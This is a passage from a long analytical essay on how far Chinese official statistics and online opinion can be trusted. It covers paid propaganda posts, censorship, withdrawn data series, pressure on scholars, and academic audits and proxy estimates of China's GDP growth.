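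| Posts in China | 0.7255 × 617.58 million users | 448 million |

The calculation multiplies by 20.06 million internet users in Jiangxi and then divides by 14.68 million, which raises the rate per user for no reason. Using either figure both times would keep the rate at 0.531 and give a national total of about 328 million.

A bigger uncertainty is whether one district can represent China. If propaganda workers elsewhere were half as active as those in Zhanggong, the total would fall by half. The emails also leave out any posts by the police or the Communist Youth League, which might follow different rules. "Hundreds of millions" is a fair reading of the evidence, but the evidence is too limited to support a figure as precise as 448 million.

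The content of the posts is better established, and it surprised the researchers. The leaked posts hardly ever argued with the government's critics, although journalists, scholars and Chinese internet users had all thought that the 50-cent party did this. Most were cheerful and patriotic, and they tended to come in bursts around events that might lead to protests. The researchers also identified likely members elsewhere in China and asked them indirectly about their work. Some 59 percent admitted to it, compared with 57 percent of known members from the leak and 19 percent of a comparison group.

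A foreigner who dismisses every fierce nationalist online as a paid government worker is therefore probably wrong about most of them. King and colleagues estimate that about 212 million fabricated posts a year went to commercial sites, out of some 80 billion posts in total, or about 1 in 380. Their own figure of 1 in 178 appears to count the posts on government sites as well. Over a year, such a small share would hardly affect a measure of public mood. But during a tense week, when the posts arrive together and analysts are paying the most attention, it could make the public look more contented than it is.

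### Do the findings still hold?

Nearly all of this evidence is more than a decade old. The deletion study used posts from 2011, the experiment took place in 2013, the Weibo posts end in 2013 and the leaked emails end in 2014. Xi Jinping became Party leader only in November 2012. Qin and colleagues report that the government tightened media control after 2013, and that the American organization Freedom House has ranked China's internet the least free in the world since 2015. Many users have also moved from Weibo to WeChat, where much of the conversation is private.

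One reason for tolerating criticism may also have disappeared. King and colleagues thought censors targeted whole events partly because judging posts one by one was too hard, and that no software of the time could do it as accurately as human readers. Language models can now do it cheaply. The government may still want to learn from complaints, which is Lorentzen's explanation for its tolerance, but it no longer has to let people publish them to find out what they say.

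Scholars' recent accounts suggest that more subjects are now forbidden. For *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response*, Ito, Lim and colleagues (2026) surveyed China specialists in Japan in March 2025. Some described direct or indirect warnings about subjects such as poverty, environmental problems and feminism. Several worried about official pressure to promote a "bright future" for the Chinese economy. In the studies of the early 2010s, people could safely complain about subjects like economic policy.

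These reports cover research, not social media posts, so they don't show that censors now delete all economic criticism. Someone would have to repeat the 2013 experiment to find out. Until then, analysts can use the old studies to interpret posts from the Hu Jintao era and Xi's first years, but should not assume that complaints survive as often in 2026.

### Statistics that stop appearing

In June 2023 the official unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24 in Chinese cities reached 21.3 percent, a record. In August, the NBS announced that it would stop publishing the figure while it improved its methods. It resumed publication in January 2024 with a new series that left out students, and the rate for December 2023 was 14.9 percent.

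A government worried about graduates may reasonably want to count them separately from students, since a graduate who needs a salary is in a different position from a student who wants a few hours of work in a café. But the usual international definition of unemployment includes students who are looking for work and available to start, and the NBS could have kept publishing the old series while it prepared the new one. It stopped just after a record high, as millions of new graduates were entering the job market, so embarrassment is the more likely explanation for the timing.

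In the NBS's favor, it interrupted the bad news for only several months. It published the new rate even when it reached 18.9 percent in August 2025, the highest since the change. But the new definition did lasting harm to comparisons over time. A chart with both 21.3 and 14.9 percent shows a dramatic improvement, some or all of which may come from the change in definition.

Journalists have found many more gaps. The South China Morning Post reported in 2023 that hundreds of data series were missing. In May 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had stopped publishing hundreds of data points that researchers and investors once used, including figures on land sales, foreign investment, cremations and soy sauce production.

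Some of these examples are more suspicious than others. The Ministry of Civil Affairs left cremations out of its report for the last quarter of 2022, when Covid was spreading through the country and foreigners were trying to estimate the death toll. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for that timing. The soy sauce series may have ended because nobody in the government needed it. In August 2024, China's stock exchanges stopped publishing daily figures on foreigners' net purchases of mainland shares through Hong Kong. They had a plausible technical reason, since they did not publish such figures for other investors, but foreigners had also been selling.

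A count of missing series cannot show whether officials were hiding bad news or doing ordinary housekeeping. Statistical agencies everywhere drop old series, and the NBS and other Chinese agencies publish so many that a few hundred could disappear for routine reasons. A better test would take all the series that existed in, say, 2019 and compare how often officials dropped those that later improved and those that worsened. Dropping 10 percent of the worsening series but only 2 percent of the improving ones would be strong evidence of concealment, while equal rates would suggest housekeeping. The newspapers' lists include only the series that vanished, so nobody can calculate these rates from them.

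Selective withdrawal of weak data makes the economy look stronger than it is, even if every published number is accurate. An analyst who builds an index of the economy from 20 series and loses the four weakest will see the index rise. She can avoid this by choosing her list of series in advance and recalculating the earlier years without the lost ones, so that every year is measured with the same series.

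### Pressure on scholars

Academics who study China have to think about visas, interviews and the safety of the people who help them. *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (Greitens and Truex, 2019) presents the first systematic survey of how often these academics encounter repression. In 2018, the researchers emailed 1,967 social scientists at institutions outside mainland China, mostly in Western countries, and 562 replied. About 9 percent said that the authorities had invited them "to tea", a euphemism for questioning, in the previous ten years. About 5 percent of those who were not Chinese citizens reported difficulty getting a visa, and 2 percent believed that China had banned them.

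Ito and his co-authors adapted this survey for Japan and received 362 valid responses.

| | Greitens and Truex, 2018 | Ito and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Could not see archival material | 21% | 7.5% |
| Authorities approached Chinese contacts | 12% | 7.7% |
| Described research in different words | 48.9% | 16.6% |
| Made a project less sensitive | 23.7% | 13.8% |
| Gave up a project | 15.5% | 10.5% |

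The lower figures for 2025 don't mean that conditions have improved. Almost half of the Japanese sample worked on history, literature or philosophy, and some of these subjects, such as ancient poetry, seldom draw police attention. Only 35 percent of the sample had visited mainland China for research since the Wuhan lockdown of January 2020, and researchers who don't go can't be turned away from archives there. In *Researching China in Hard Times*, Truex later described the incidents in the 2018 survey as "rare but real". Ito and colleagues also cite his argument that long fieldwork became nearly impossible after 2020.

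Some of the difference may come from who replied. The response rate was 28.6 percent for the 2018 survey and 63.1 percent for the survey in Japan. Scholars with a bad experience had more reason to fill in the 2018 survey. In the extreme case, if officials had questioned none of the people who did not respond, the true rate of questioning would be below 3 percent instead of 9. The survey could also have understated the rate, because scholars who had stopped studying China may not have been on the mailing list.

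Only 28 of the respondents in 2018 were economists, so that survey provides little evidence about the people who estimate Chinese growth. In Japan, about 70 respondents worked in economics, business or public policy. Some 14 percent of them, only about ten people, reported interrogation, detention or another serious form of pressure. That was one of the highest rates of any discipline, which is striking because most researchers in the field would not consider their subject dangerous. Ito and his co-authors suggest that Japanese economists attract attention because they traditionally do interviews and local fieldwork.

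Threats affect many more scholars than the authorities contact. In the 2018 survey, 70 percent agreed that self-censorship was a problem in the field. Advice from supervisors may also steer students away from research that would have changed people's minds. In Japan, 43 percent of those who supervised graduate students had encouraged students to consider political sensitivity when choosing a topic, or to reconsider a topic because of it.

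It is less clear that fear changes what scholars conclude. Scholars who answered the open-ended questions in 2018 objected to altering findings, and many said they kept quiet to protect Chinese colleagues rather than their own careers. However, anyone who did change their conclusions would be unlikely to admit it. Greitens and Truex also asked how important different influences on research were. Twenty percent rated political pressure from China very important, compared with 41 percent for the demands of tenure and promotion.

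The pressure probably distorts the choice of subjects more than the findings. Researchers who depend on visits and interviews will tend to choose safer topics, which leaves out some of the worst behavior. Scholars who have lost access have less reason to be tactful, and they must often rely on leaked files, exiles and satellite images, sources that are more likely to reveal abuses than ordinary administration. Some respondents thought repression had, on balance, made research more critical of the Party. One knew of colleagues who saw a ban as a "badge of honour".

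### Reporters, investigators and economists

In March 2020 China expelled American journalists at the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post, after the United States limited how many Chinese citizens could work there for Chinese state media. Some continued to cover China from Taipei, Seoul or elsewhere. Of the correspondents in China who answered the Foreign Correspondents' Club of China's survey for 2023, about four in five reported interference, harassment or violence.

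A reporter outside the country can still read company accounts and interview exiles, but can't see that a shopping mall is half-empty on weekdays or full at weekends. The loss affects good news as well as bad. Local scandals go unreported because no foreign reporter is there to investigate them, and ordinary life gets less attention than statements from Beijing and Washington. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

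Commercial investigators face similar risks. A revised anti-espionage law that took effect in July 2023 extended the definition of espionage beyond state secrets to other documents and data related to national security and interests, without clearly defining those interests. The same month, Beijing's statistics bureau fined the Mintz Group, an American firm that checks the backgrounds of companies, about $1.5 million for investigating without approval. Such firms specialize in finding hidden debts and undisclosed owners. When they leave or become more cautious, investors have to rely more on Chinese companies' own reports, which usually present the companies favorably.

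Chinese economists can be punished for a single remark. Gao Shanwen, then chief economist at the state-owned brokerage SDIC Securities, said at an event in Washington in December 2024 that nobody knew China's true growth rate. He speculated that it might have averaged around 2 percent over the previous two or three years, when the official figures were close to 5 percent. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that Xi Jinping had ordered an investigation and that the authorities had barred Gao from speaking in public.

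Gao's punishment shows that his remark was unwelcome. Foreigners often cite the case as evidence that growth really was 2 percent, but a false estimate of 2 percent would have been just as embarrassing as a true one. If officials would have silenced Gao either way, we can't infer from his silence whether he was right. His estimate has to be judged on its evidence, and he himself called it speculation.

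The case is much more informative about other Chinese economists. They can say on television that growth is 5 percent, but they have a good reason to keep quiet if they think it is 2 percent. A foreign journalist who calls ten of them and averages the answers will therefore get a number that is too high. She may do better by asking about a narrow subject, such as orders at textile factories, where an honest answer is less likely to end an economist's career.

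### The market for alarm

Foreign investors who have bet against Chinese shares have a reason to sound pessimistic. So do foreign journalists, because stories about disappearing data attract more readers than stories about data published on schedule. Beijing's secrecy also makes alarming claims hard to disprove, since the figures that might refute them are often missing or distrusted.

This happened with an estimate of youth unemployment, even though the original work was careful. In July 2023, a month before the NBS suspended the series, the Peking University economist Zhang Dandan published an article on the website of the financial magazine Caixin. She calculated that if 16 million young people who were neither studying nor looking for work counted as unemployed, the rate for March might have been as high as 46.5 percent instead of the official 19.7. The article soon disappeared from the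 site, and the higher number spread around the world as China's "real" youth unemployment rate. But no country's standard unemployment rate includes people who are not looking for work. Zhang had drawn attention to a serious problem that the official rate left out, but had not shown that the rate was false.

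## Audits of the official statistics

Outsiders can check whether China's published figures are consistent with each other, although they cannot inspect the records behind its GDP figures. If factories report much more output while using less electricity and paying less tax, the discrepancy needs explaining. Economists have run checks like this for more than 25 years and have found many contradictions, but they have had more trouble agreeing on the causes.

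The official figures could be wrong for four main reasons. Local officials may inflate the figures they send to Beijing, and the National Bureau of Statistics (NBS) may not fully correct them. The NBS may smooth the national series, understating both booms and slumps. It may use a poor method in good faith. Or it may knowingly publish a false national figure. The cause matters to anyone who uses the figures, because smoothing can make every annual figure wrong while leaving a ten-year average nearly right, and a poor method can make growth look too low as easily as too high.

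### Rawski, Holz and the growth of 1998

China reported growth of 7.8 percent for 1998, during the Asian financial crisis. The economist Thomas Rawski did not believe this figure. In *What is happening to China's GDP statistics?*, Rawski (2001) pointed out that real GDP had officially grown 24.7 percent from 1997 to 2000, while energy consumption had fallen 12.8 percent. China would have had to cut the energy it used per unit of output by 30 percent in three years. Energy use had risen during earlier booms in Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and China itself. In 1998, industrial production officially rose 10.75 percent, but physical output fell for 53 of 94 major products.

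Rawski used air travel to estimate how fast the economy grew in 1998. Airlines were routinely cutting domestic fares by 30 to 40 percent, and most passengers were prosperous people whose incomes were probably rising faster than average. Air travel should therefore have grown faster than the economy, but passenger miles on domestic routes rose only 2.2 percent. Rawski took this as a generous upper limit for GDP growth. For 1997 to 2001, he suggested total growth of between 0.4 and 11.4 percent, compared with the official figure of 34.5 percent.

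Rawski called these figures "little more than guesses". The airline argument, for example, is inconclusive because a single industry can have a bad year in a growing economy, especially if a regional crisis keeps business travelers at home. Newspapers and magazines were less cautious. The University Times' *China exaggerated economic growth, prof's research shows* reports that Rawski cringed at some of the coverage, and mentions a Business Week cover story headlined "How Much Is China Cooking Its Numbers?" An NBS official reasonably asked why Rawski thought he could do better if the bureau couldn't measure China's GDP.

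In *The quality of China's GDP statistics*, Holz (2014) re-examined the evidence and did not find it compelling. The energy and product data mostly covered firms that reported directly to the statisticians. The NBS changed the definition of that group in 1998, so some of the apparent fall in energy use could have come from counting different firms. In a separate article, Rawski had also added up incomes and found real growth of 5.7 percent for 1998. Holz applied the NBS's revised deflator to the same incomes and got 7.2 percent, not far from the official 7.8.

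Other evidence from those years is hard to interpret. The economist Nicholas Lardy argued that imports, tax revenue and credit supported the official growth rates. But Holz also cites Movshuk (2002), who thought imports and tax revenue had risen partly because the government was cracking down on smuggling and tax evasion.

Holz then looked for signs that someone had invented the numbers. In many large collections of figures, the share beginning with each digit falls from about 30 percent for 1 to less than 5 percent for 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. People who make up numbers tend to miss this pattern, but China's GDP data mostly fit it. This is only weak evidence of honesty because, as Holz acknowledged, a statistician who knows the law could invent data that fit it, and raising every figure by 2 percent would barely disturb the pattern. He concluded that nobody had proved falsification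 at the national level, but that the NBS could manipulate some data with almost no risk of discovery.

Holz also found signs that the official figures were too low. After an economic census in 2004, the NBS raised its estimate of that year's GDP by 16.8 percent and its estimate of average growth for 1992 to 2004 from 9.2 to 9.9 percent. Holz calculated that the average would have been 10.9 percent if the NBS had kept its original price indices for the main sectors. The NBS never explained why it had changed them.

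### Why the provinces added up to more than the country

In 2002 every province reported growth above the national rate of 8.0 percent, according to China Economic Review's *Provincial puzzle*. The provinces cannot all have grown faster than the country, since national growth is an average of provincial growth. The NBS had stopped relying on provincial GDP for its national figure in 1998, but it kept publishing the provincial figures without comment.

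*A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compares the provinces' combined GDP with the national figure. The provincial total was 5 or 6 percent below the national figure in the mid-1990s, passed it in 2003, and was about 6 percent above it by 2006. The gap then settled at around 5 percent.

The likely reason for the excess is that local statisticians depended on local officials, whom the Party had begun to evaluate on economic performance in the late 1990s. The statisticians' offices were formally branches of the NBS, but local governments funded them and decided who got promoted. After 2003, almost all the excess was in industrial output when GDP was measured by production, and in investment when it was measured by spending. Local and national figures for consumption matched. By 2016, the investment reported by the provinces exceeded the NBS's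 figure by an amount equal to 13 percent of GDP. Local statisticians had no data on trade with other provinces, so they used net exports to balance their accounts. Much of the extra investment therefore appeared as goods that had supposedly come from elsewhere.

The NBS corrects for this by comparing the original survey returns, which it holds, with economic censuses and with records such as land sales, vehicle registrations and customs data. Its own national total in these years was about 5 percent lower than the provinces' sum, but it did not publish a corrected figure for each province. In a comment published with the study by Chen and colleagues, the economist Wei Xiong suggested that the NBS may not have wanted to embarrass provincial leaders, some of whom sat on the Politburo.

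The mismatch is strong evidence that local officials inflated their figures. It is also evidence that the NBS knew and acted on it, so the mismatch alone cannot show that the national figure was wrong. The researchers needed a second estimate of output to show that.

### Tax records as a second estimate

Value-added tax revenue provides a check on the official GDP figures. A factory that buys materials for 60 yuan and sells its products for 100 owes tax on the difference of 40 yuan, which is roughly what it adds to GDP. The standard rate was 17 percent. Tax officials could compare a firm's declared purchases with its suppliers' declared sales, which made cheating difficult. Local governments had little reason to exaggerate the revenue, because until 2016 they had to send 75 percent of it to the central government.

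If tax rules and evasion stay the same, tax revenue should grow as fast as industrial value added. In the early 2000s it grew faster, probably because enforcement was improving. After 2007 it grew more slowly, so it fell from 12.9 percent of official industrial value added in 2007 to 9.3 percent in 2016. In 2015 and 2016, revenue shrank even though official industrial value added grew.

For the years from 2010 onward, Chen and colleagues replaced the official growth of industrial output and of wholesale and retail trade with the growth of tax revenue from each. This lowered GDP, so the spending measure of GDP had to fall too. They trusted the official figures for consumption and foreign trade, so they cut investment. Since most construction counts as investment, they also reduced construction output. The table shows how each step changed average nominal growth.

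| Estimate | Average growth per year, 2010–2016 |
|---|---|
| Official | 11.50% |
| Industry adjusted | 10.37% |
| Industry and trade adjusted | 9.96% |
| Industry, trade and construction adjusted | 9.65% |

The last figure is about 1.8 percentage points below the official one. When the researchers converted it to real growth using official price indices, they found that the official figures overstated growth by about 2 points a year, enough to overstate real GDP in 2016 by 13 percent. Another commonly cited figure, 1.7 points, comes from an abstract by Chen and colleagues that covers 2008 to 2016.

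The calculation depends on three assumptions: that industrial figures had been unreliable since the late 2000s, that figures for most of the rest of the economy were sound, and that tax revenue rose and fell in proportion to true industrial output. The researchers considered the third the strongest, and it has drawn the most criticism. In 2009 the government began letting firms nationwide deduct the tax on new equipment, which reduced revenue even if output did not change. Starting the adjustment in 2010 avoids most of this problem. But the economist David Dollar, in another published comment, noted that China also brought back tax exemptions for exporters during the global financial crisis. For several years afterward, exports could have recovered without producing more tax.

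The researchers also used a second method that did not require tax data. They used provincial figures from before 2008 to measure how industrial output was related to other indicators, including electricity use, rail cargo and foreign trade, then used those relationships to predict output in later years. The version without tax records or satellite images of night lights gave average growth of 10.88 percent, only 0.62 points below the official figure.

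Dollar found that almost all the disagreement between the two methods came from 2010 and 2011. For those years, the tax method implied that official growth was 3.3 points too high, while the statistical model implied that it was 0.4 points too low. For 2012 to 2016, the methods implied similar overstatements of 1.3 and 1.0 points. An overstatement of about 1 point a year is therefore much better supported than the headline figure of 1.8. Even the 1-point estimate could be too low, because the model uses the figures from before 2008 as a baseline and cannot detect any exaggeration already in them.

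Xiong raised the possibility that officials had inflated the tax records too. Liaoning, Tianjin and Inner Mongolia all admitted to overstating revenue as well as GDP. If overstating revenue had become more common over time, true growth would have been even lower than the tax-based estimate. But the admissions may not be reliable either, because they usually came from new leaders who could blame a disgraced predecessor and hoped to get more money from Beijing by making their province look poorer.

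Eswar Prasad, another economist at the same discussion, thought GDP might instead be undercounted, because services made up more than half of the economy and had grown mostly in areas where value-added tax was hard to collect. Chang-Tai Hsieh, one of the four researchers, replied that the team had no good tax data for most services and had used the official figures.

Revisions in two provinces allow a rough test of the tax method. After anti-corruption investigators arrested local leaders, Liaoning published a GDP figure for 2016 that was 22 percent below the previous year's, and Inner Mongolia later published one that was 11 percent lower. Estimates from the tax method had suggested that their 2015 figures were too high by 9 and 15 percent respectively. The estimates were right that both provinces had exaggerated, but wrong about the amounts and about which province had exaggerated more.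 They showed no exaggeration in Guangdong and Zhejiang, two rich coastal provinces. Hsieh himself did not think China's statistics were very far from the truth, and he considered zero growth incompatible with what anyone could see.

### Food budgets and the price of oil

Tax records can show how many yuan the economy produced, but not whether the official price indices are right.

Emi Nakamura, Jón Steinsson and Miao Liu used the spending diaries of urban families to test the official price indices. Richer families spend a smaller share of their budget on food, a pattern economists call an Engel curve. Suppose the share falls by one percentage point whenever a family becomes 10 percent richer. If a family's spending in yuan and official prices both rise 10 percent, the family should be no better off and its food share should stay the same. If the share falls by a point instead, the family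 is behaving as though it had become 10 percent richer, which suggests that prices did not rise.

From 1995 to 2000, Chinese families spent less on necessities than official figures for their real spending would predict, so inflation was probably lower than reported and growth was higher. The pattern reversed in 2007 and 2008. The American Economic Association's *Do Chinese government inflation data hold up to scrutiny?* (2016) reports that researchers' estimates from household spending put inflation at 15 to 20 percent a year, when the official rate was about 5 percent. The official figures understated growth in the first period and overstated it in the second, as they would if they had been smoothed.

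The study is more convincing about the direction of the errors than about their size. Its method implies that prices fell 8 or 9 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, so a basket of goods would have cost at least a third less after five years, which is hard to believe. Changing tastes may have distorted the estimates, although families shifted their spending in the same way across many kinds of goods. Pork prices also rose 87 percent in a year in 2007 because of a pig disease, and expensive pork can raise a family's food share even if other prices hardly change. Still, the study suggests that official growth figures for the late 1990s were too low, which contradicts Rawski's view that they were far too high.

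Nakamura and her colleagues thought measurement problems were a more likely explanation than political interference. One such problem is single deflation. Value added is output minus inputs, so statisticians should adjust each for its own price changes, but for most industries the NBS adjusts value added using output prices alone.

Suppose a refinery buys crude oil for 80 yuan and sells fuel for 100, so its value added is 20. The next year it processes the same amount, but the price of crude falls 10 percent and the price of fuel falls 5 percent. The refinery now pays 72 and earns 95, so its value added is 23. Single deflation divides 23 by 0.95 to get 24.2, which makes the refinery appear to have grown 21 percent when it has not grown.

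Something similar may have happened across the economy in 2015, when import prices were falling fast. In *Deflating China's Nominal GDP Growth*, Lai and Zhu (2020) adjusted inputs and outputs separately for price changes and made a second estimate from spending data. They concluded that the NBS underestimated inflation that year by 1.5 to 3 percentage points and overestimated real growth by the same amount. If both this conclusion and the tax method's estimate of growth in yuan are right, real growth in 2015 was between about 3 and 4.6 percent, compared with an official 6.9 percent.

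Over the full period from 2004 to 2018, however, Lai and Zhu's method barely changed average growth. The official deflator was generally too high in booms and too low in slumps. A bureau that wanted to flatter the government could produce this result on purpose, but an honest bureau could also produce it by using single deflation.

### New leaders and missed targets

In 2016, Jeremy Wallace tested whether officials falsify figures most when it helps them most, by comparing the growth of GDP and electricity use in each province. Good Authority's *China inflates its GDP statistics* explains that he considered the electricity figures less likely to be false because they get less attention. Wallace found that GDP grew faster than electricity use by a wider margin in years when a province changed leaders, when a good growth rate would be especially useful to officials.

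But other things may change along with the leadership. A new governor might close steel mills that use a lot of power, for example, which would widen the gap even if no one falsified the figures. Some electricity data may be falsified too. In 2012 the New York Times reported that local officials had forced power plants to hide a slowdown, although Holz cites an energy specialist who thought this hardly feasible at the five companies that produced half of China's electricity. Even if Wallace is right, the figures of a province that exaggerates only when its leaders change need not be biased over the longer run.

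*Informal Institutions and Authoritarian Information Systems* (Jiang and Wallace, 2017) uses a computer model to estimate a "plausible growth rate" and subtracts it from the reported rate to measure falsification. This method risks counting real growth as falsification when the model fails to predict it.

Another test compares provinces' reported growth with their targets. If provinces reported growth accurately, about as many should land just below their targets as just above. Good Authority's *Here's why it matters that China is admitting that its statistics are unreliable* describes a working paper in which very few provinces missed their targets and many barely exceeded them. Officials may have changed the figures, borrowed late in the year to fund construction, or chosen targets they knew they could reach. Tax or electricity data could help distinguish these explanations, since a province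 that really grew faster should usually collect more tax and use more electricity.

The national growth figures sometimes fall short of the government's target. The NBS reported growth of 6.9 percent for 2015, against a target of about 7 percent, and 3.0 percent for 2022, against a target of about 5.5 percent. Growth in the second quarter of 2026 was 4.3 percent, below the year's target range of 4.5 to 5 percent, although first-half growth was within the range at 4.7 percent (Ma 2026, *China's second-quarter GDP misses mark, with lowest result since end of 2022*).

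These misses show that the NBS does not always report the number leaders asked for, but its numbers could still be wrong. Lockdowns had closed much of Shanghai for two months in 2022, and hardly anyone would have believed a figure of 5.5 percent. A bureau that inflated bad results might also have reported 3.0 percent if true growth had been 1 or 2 percent. Xiong wrote that the NBS may have no general wish to exaggerate but may be reluctant to report growth far below a target.

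### The girls who turned up later

Suspicion about Chinese data can also mislead outsiders. The 1990 census counted far fewer baby girls than baby boys, and foreigners often assumed that parents had aborted, abandoned or killed the missing girls. In 2016 Yaojiang Shi and John Kennedy argued in the China Quarterly that many of them were alive. Parents who had broken the one-child policy often did not register a daughter for years, and village officials, who had birth quotas to meet, allowed it.

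Shi and Kennedy compared the number of infants in the 1990 census with the number of 20-year-olds in the 2010 census. A generation should get smaller as it ages, but the 2010 count was about 4 million higher, and the additional women outnumbered the additional men by about 1 million. If the same thing happened every year for 25 years, about 25 million of the girls thought to be missing from the population had been born but not recorded.

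The demographer Yong Cai disputed this in a reply, and Shi and Kennedy defended their work. The total is much less certain than the result for 1990. Ultrasound scans, which can show the sex of a fetus, became more common after 1990, so more of the girls missing from later birth data may never have been born. Later censuses still show many more men than women among people born around 2000. Sex-selective abortion did happen, but the early birth data exaggerated its extent. Local officials had falsified the figures to meet a target, as they usually do when they falsify data, but in this case the result made China look worse.

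### Reforms and the official defense

The NBS has tried for decades to take control of its data from local governments. In 1998 it led a national campaign against false reporting, with help from the Party's discipline inspectors. Until 2002 it asked factories to calculate the value of their output at old prices, which tended to exaggerate growth. It then relied more on independent price indices. In 2012 it began requiring larger firms to enter their figures directly into an online database that it controlled.

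Local officials found ways around this. In 2013 the NBS announced that 71 firms in Henglan, a township in Guangdong, had together reported about four times their true output. The bureau's most direct response was to take over the calculation of provincial GDP, starting with the figures for 2019. The mismatch between provincial and national GDP figures has since largely disappeared. The provincial figures are now more consistent, but outsiders can no longer compare two separate calculations, which was a useful test.

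In 2014 Xu Xianchun, a deputy head of the NBS, publicly agreed with critics that local offices inflated investment figures, and blamed unrealistic targets. The following year he defended the national growth rate, arguing that critics were confusing the GDP deflator with consumer and factory prices and denying that single deflation had exaggerated growth. He was right that the deflator need not match consumer prices. But Lai and Zhu used a proper deflator for the whole economy and still found a large error for 2015, so his defense does not refute their criticism.

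Deliberate falsification of the national figure is the hardest of the four explanations to test, but it has probably happened. Holz cites an account of New Year's Eve 1975, when two Politburo members called in officials of the State Planning Commission, which then supervised the statisticians, and told them to turn a negative growth rate into a positive one. The commission announced growth of 0.056 percent. (Holz wonders whether the account has the wrong year, since later official data show a contraction in 1976 instead.)

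Nobody has produced comparable evidence about the modern NBS. In Yicai's *Can We Really Believe China's GDP Numbers?* (2025), Mark Kruger, a former Bank of Canada economist, doubts that the bureau could systematically overstate growth, because policymakers need to know how the economy is doing. But leaders could keep a private set of figures, which weakens his argument. Prasad recalled a senior Chinese central bank official who distrusted the GDP data, made his own estimate and presented it to the cabinet. Two weeks later the NBS wrote to tell him that nobody else could legally gather GDP data.

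## Substitute measures of growth and why they disagree

Outsiders who distrust China's official growth rate can try to estimate growth from proxies for output, such as electricity use or light at night. Their results vary widely. For the third quarter of 2015, the official rate was 6.9 percent. An index from Lombard Street Research put growth at 3 percent, indices from Barclays and Capital Economics put it at around 5, and one from Bloomberg roughly matched the official rate. Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017) compared these indices in *China's GDP Growth May be Understated* and estimated that growth in the following quarter was higher than the official rate.

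The figures for 2025 also range widely, from 2.5 percent to the official 5.0 percent. Analysts use much of the same Chinese data but disagree, mainly over where to get the long-run trend, how much prices changed, and whether to believe the official investment figures.

### The three figures Li Keqiang preferred

In 2007 Li Keqiang, then Party secretary of Liaoning Province and later premier, told the American ambassador that he judged the province's economy by its electricity consumption, rail cargo and bank lending. According to Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel's *Is China Fudging Its GDP Figures?* (2019), he thought the cargo figures fairly accurate because the railway charged by weight. He said with a smile that other figures, especially GDP, were "for reference only". After WikiLeaks published the embassy's account, analysts began averaging the growth rates of these three measures into a "Li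 Keqiang index".

The conversation is good evidence that a senior official distrusted GDP figures in his own province, but weaker evidence that his three indicators suit the whole country years later. Rail freight includes a lot of coal and steel but no services such as software, so it can fall while the economy grows. It weakened as China moved from heavy industry toward services, and its growth reached a low in December 2015, when many foreigners feared a crash. Bank loans were still growing at 12 or 13 percent a year, according to *Chinese Economic Growth Doesn't Appear Overstated* (Clark, Dawson and colleagues, 2017). An index that gave loans more weight would have caused much less alarm.

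Fast growth in bank loans can be a sign of a weak economy, because Chinese authorities have encouraged banks to lend more when growth slows. When Fernald and his co-authors tested the indicators, electricity was the best single guide to economic activity and lending was one of the worst.

Even electricity and other energy data can be hard to interpret. Official figures carried by Xinhua show that energy use per unit of GDP fell 3.1 percent in the first three quarters of 2026. With GDP growth of 4.6 percent, total energy use must have risen only about 1.4 percent. The NBS may have overstated growth, but a property slump would also produce this pattern, because making cement and steel takes far more energy than providing most services.

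### Lights at night

Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin used satellite measurements of light to decide how much weight to give each of Li's indicators. Clouds and aging sensors cause errors in these measurements, while misreporting causes errors in economic statistics, so the two sets of errors should be unrelated. An indicator that grows faster in provinces where light grows faster therefore probably tracks real economic activity.

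The researchers added up the light in each of 27 provinces or groups of provinces for every year from 2004 to 2013. They then estimated how much faster light grew when one indicator grew one percentage point faster and the other two did not change. The estimates were 0.275 points for loans, 0.153 for electricity and 0.035 for rail freight. Dividing each by their total, 0.463, gives weights of 59, 33 and 8 percent. The researchers applied these weights to national growth in the three indicators, then rescaled the result to fit official GDP growth from 2005 to 2012, because an average of the indicators is not in units of GDP.

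For the last quarter of 2015 this gave growth of 8.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7.1 to 9.2. The official rate was 6.6 percent in the logarithmic units the study uses, or 6.8 in ordinary ones. Li's equal weights gave 6.3. The claim that growth may have been understated therefore depends heavily on bank loans, which kept growing while freight fell sharply.

The method could easily give loans too much weight. It leaves out any change that affects all provinces in the same year, which would include a national campaign to lend more during a slowdown. As Fernald and colleagues point out, loans could show which provinces are doing better than others without showing how the whole country is doing. The researchers had to leave out these nationwide changes because the satellites were inconsistent. A more sensitive satellite in 2010, for example, made the whole country look brighter.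 Growth in China's total light was uncorrelated with official GDP growth, so the researchers could not use the lights to measure national growth directly and used them only to set the weights on three Chinese data series.

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared reported GDP growth with growth in night-time light in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more GDP growth than democracies, especially when they had stronger reasons to exaggerate or faced weaker constraints. He estimated that autocracies overstated yearly growth by about 35 percent. In an example from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, true growth of 2 percent would be reported as 2.7 percent.

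Applied to China, this estimate would lower reported growth of 5.0 percent to 3.7 percent. But it averages over many governments and uses data that end in 2013, so it is a base rate for autocracies, not a measurement of China. An analyst who knew nothing else about Chinese statistics could reasonably start from it, then adjust for evidence about the NBS itself.

The two studies could both be right, even though they seem to contradict each other. If the NBS had overstated growth by the same proportion every year since 2005, Clark and his co-authors' estimate would include the same exaggeration, because they rescaled it to official GDP. Their result is therefore evidence only against a new exaggeration after 2012. Fernald and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin that China's reported growth was exceptionally high for its growth in night-time light.

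### An index tested against foreign trade records

Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel judged Chinese indicators by how well they tracked the country's imports, as recorded by the countries that sold the goods. Chinese officials do not control those records, and imports tend to rise and fall with the economy. The correlation between import growth and GDP growth was nearly 0.8 in countries with the best-rated statistical systems. It averaged about 0.36 in the countries with the worst-rated systems, a group that included China, presumably because their GDP figures were less accurate. China's correlation was about 0.6.

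The researchers took 14 Chinese data series, including GDP, and tried all 16,383 possible combinations of them. For each combination they calculated the first principal component, a weighted average chosen to capture as much of the variation in the series as possible. This average falls sharply if electricity, freight and factory output all slow down together, but much less if only one of them does.

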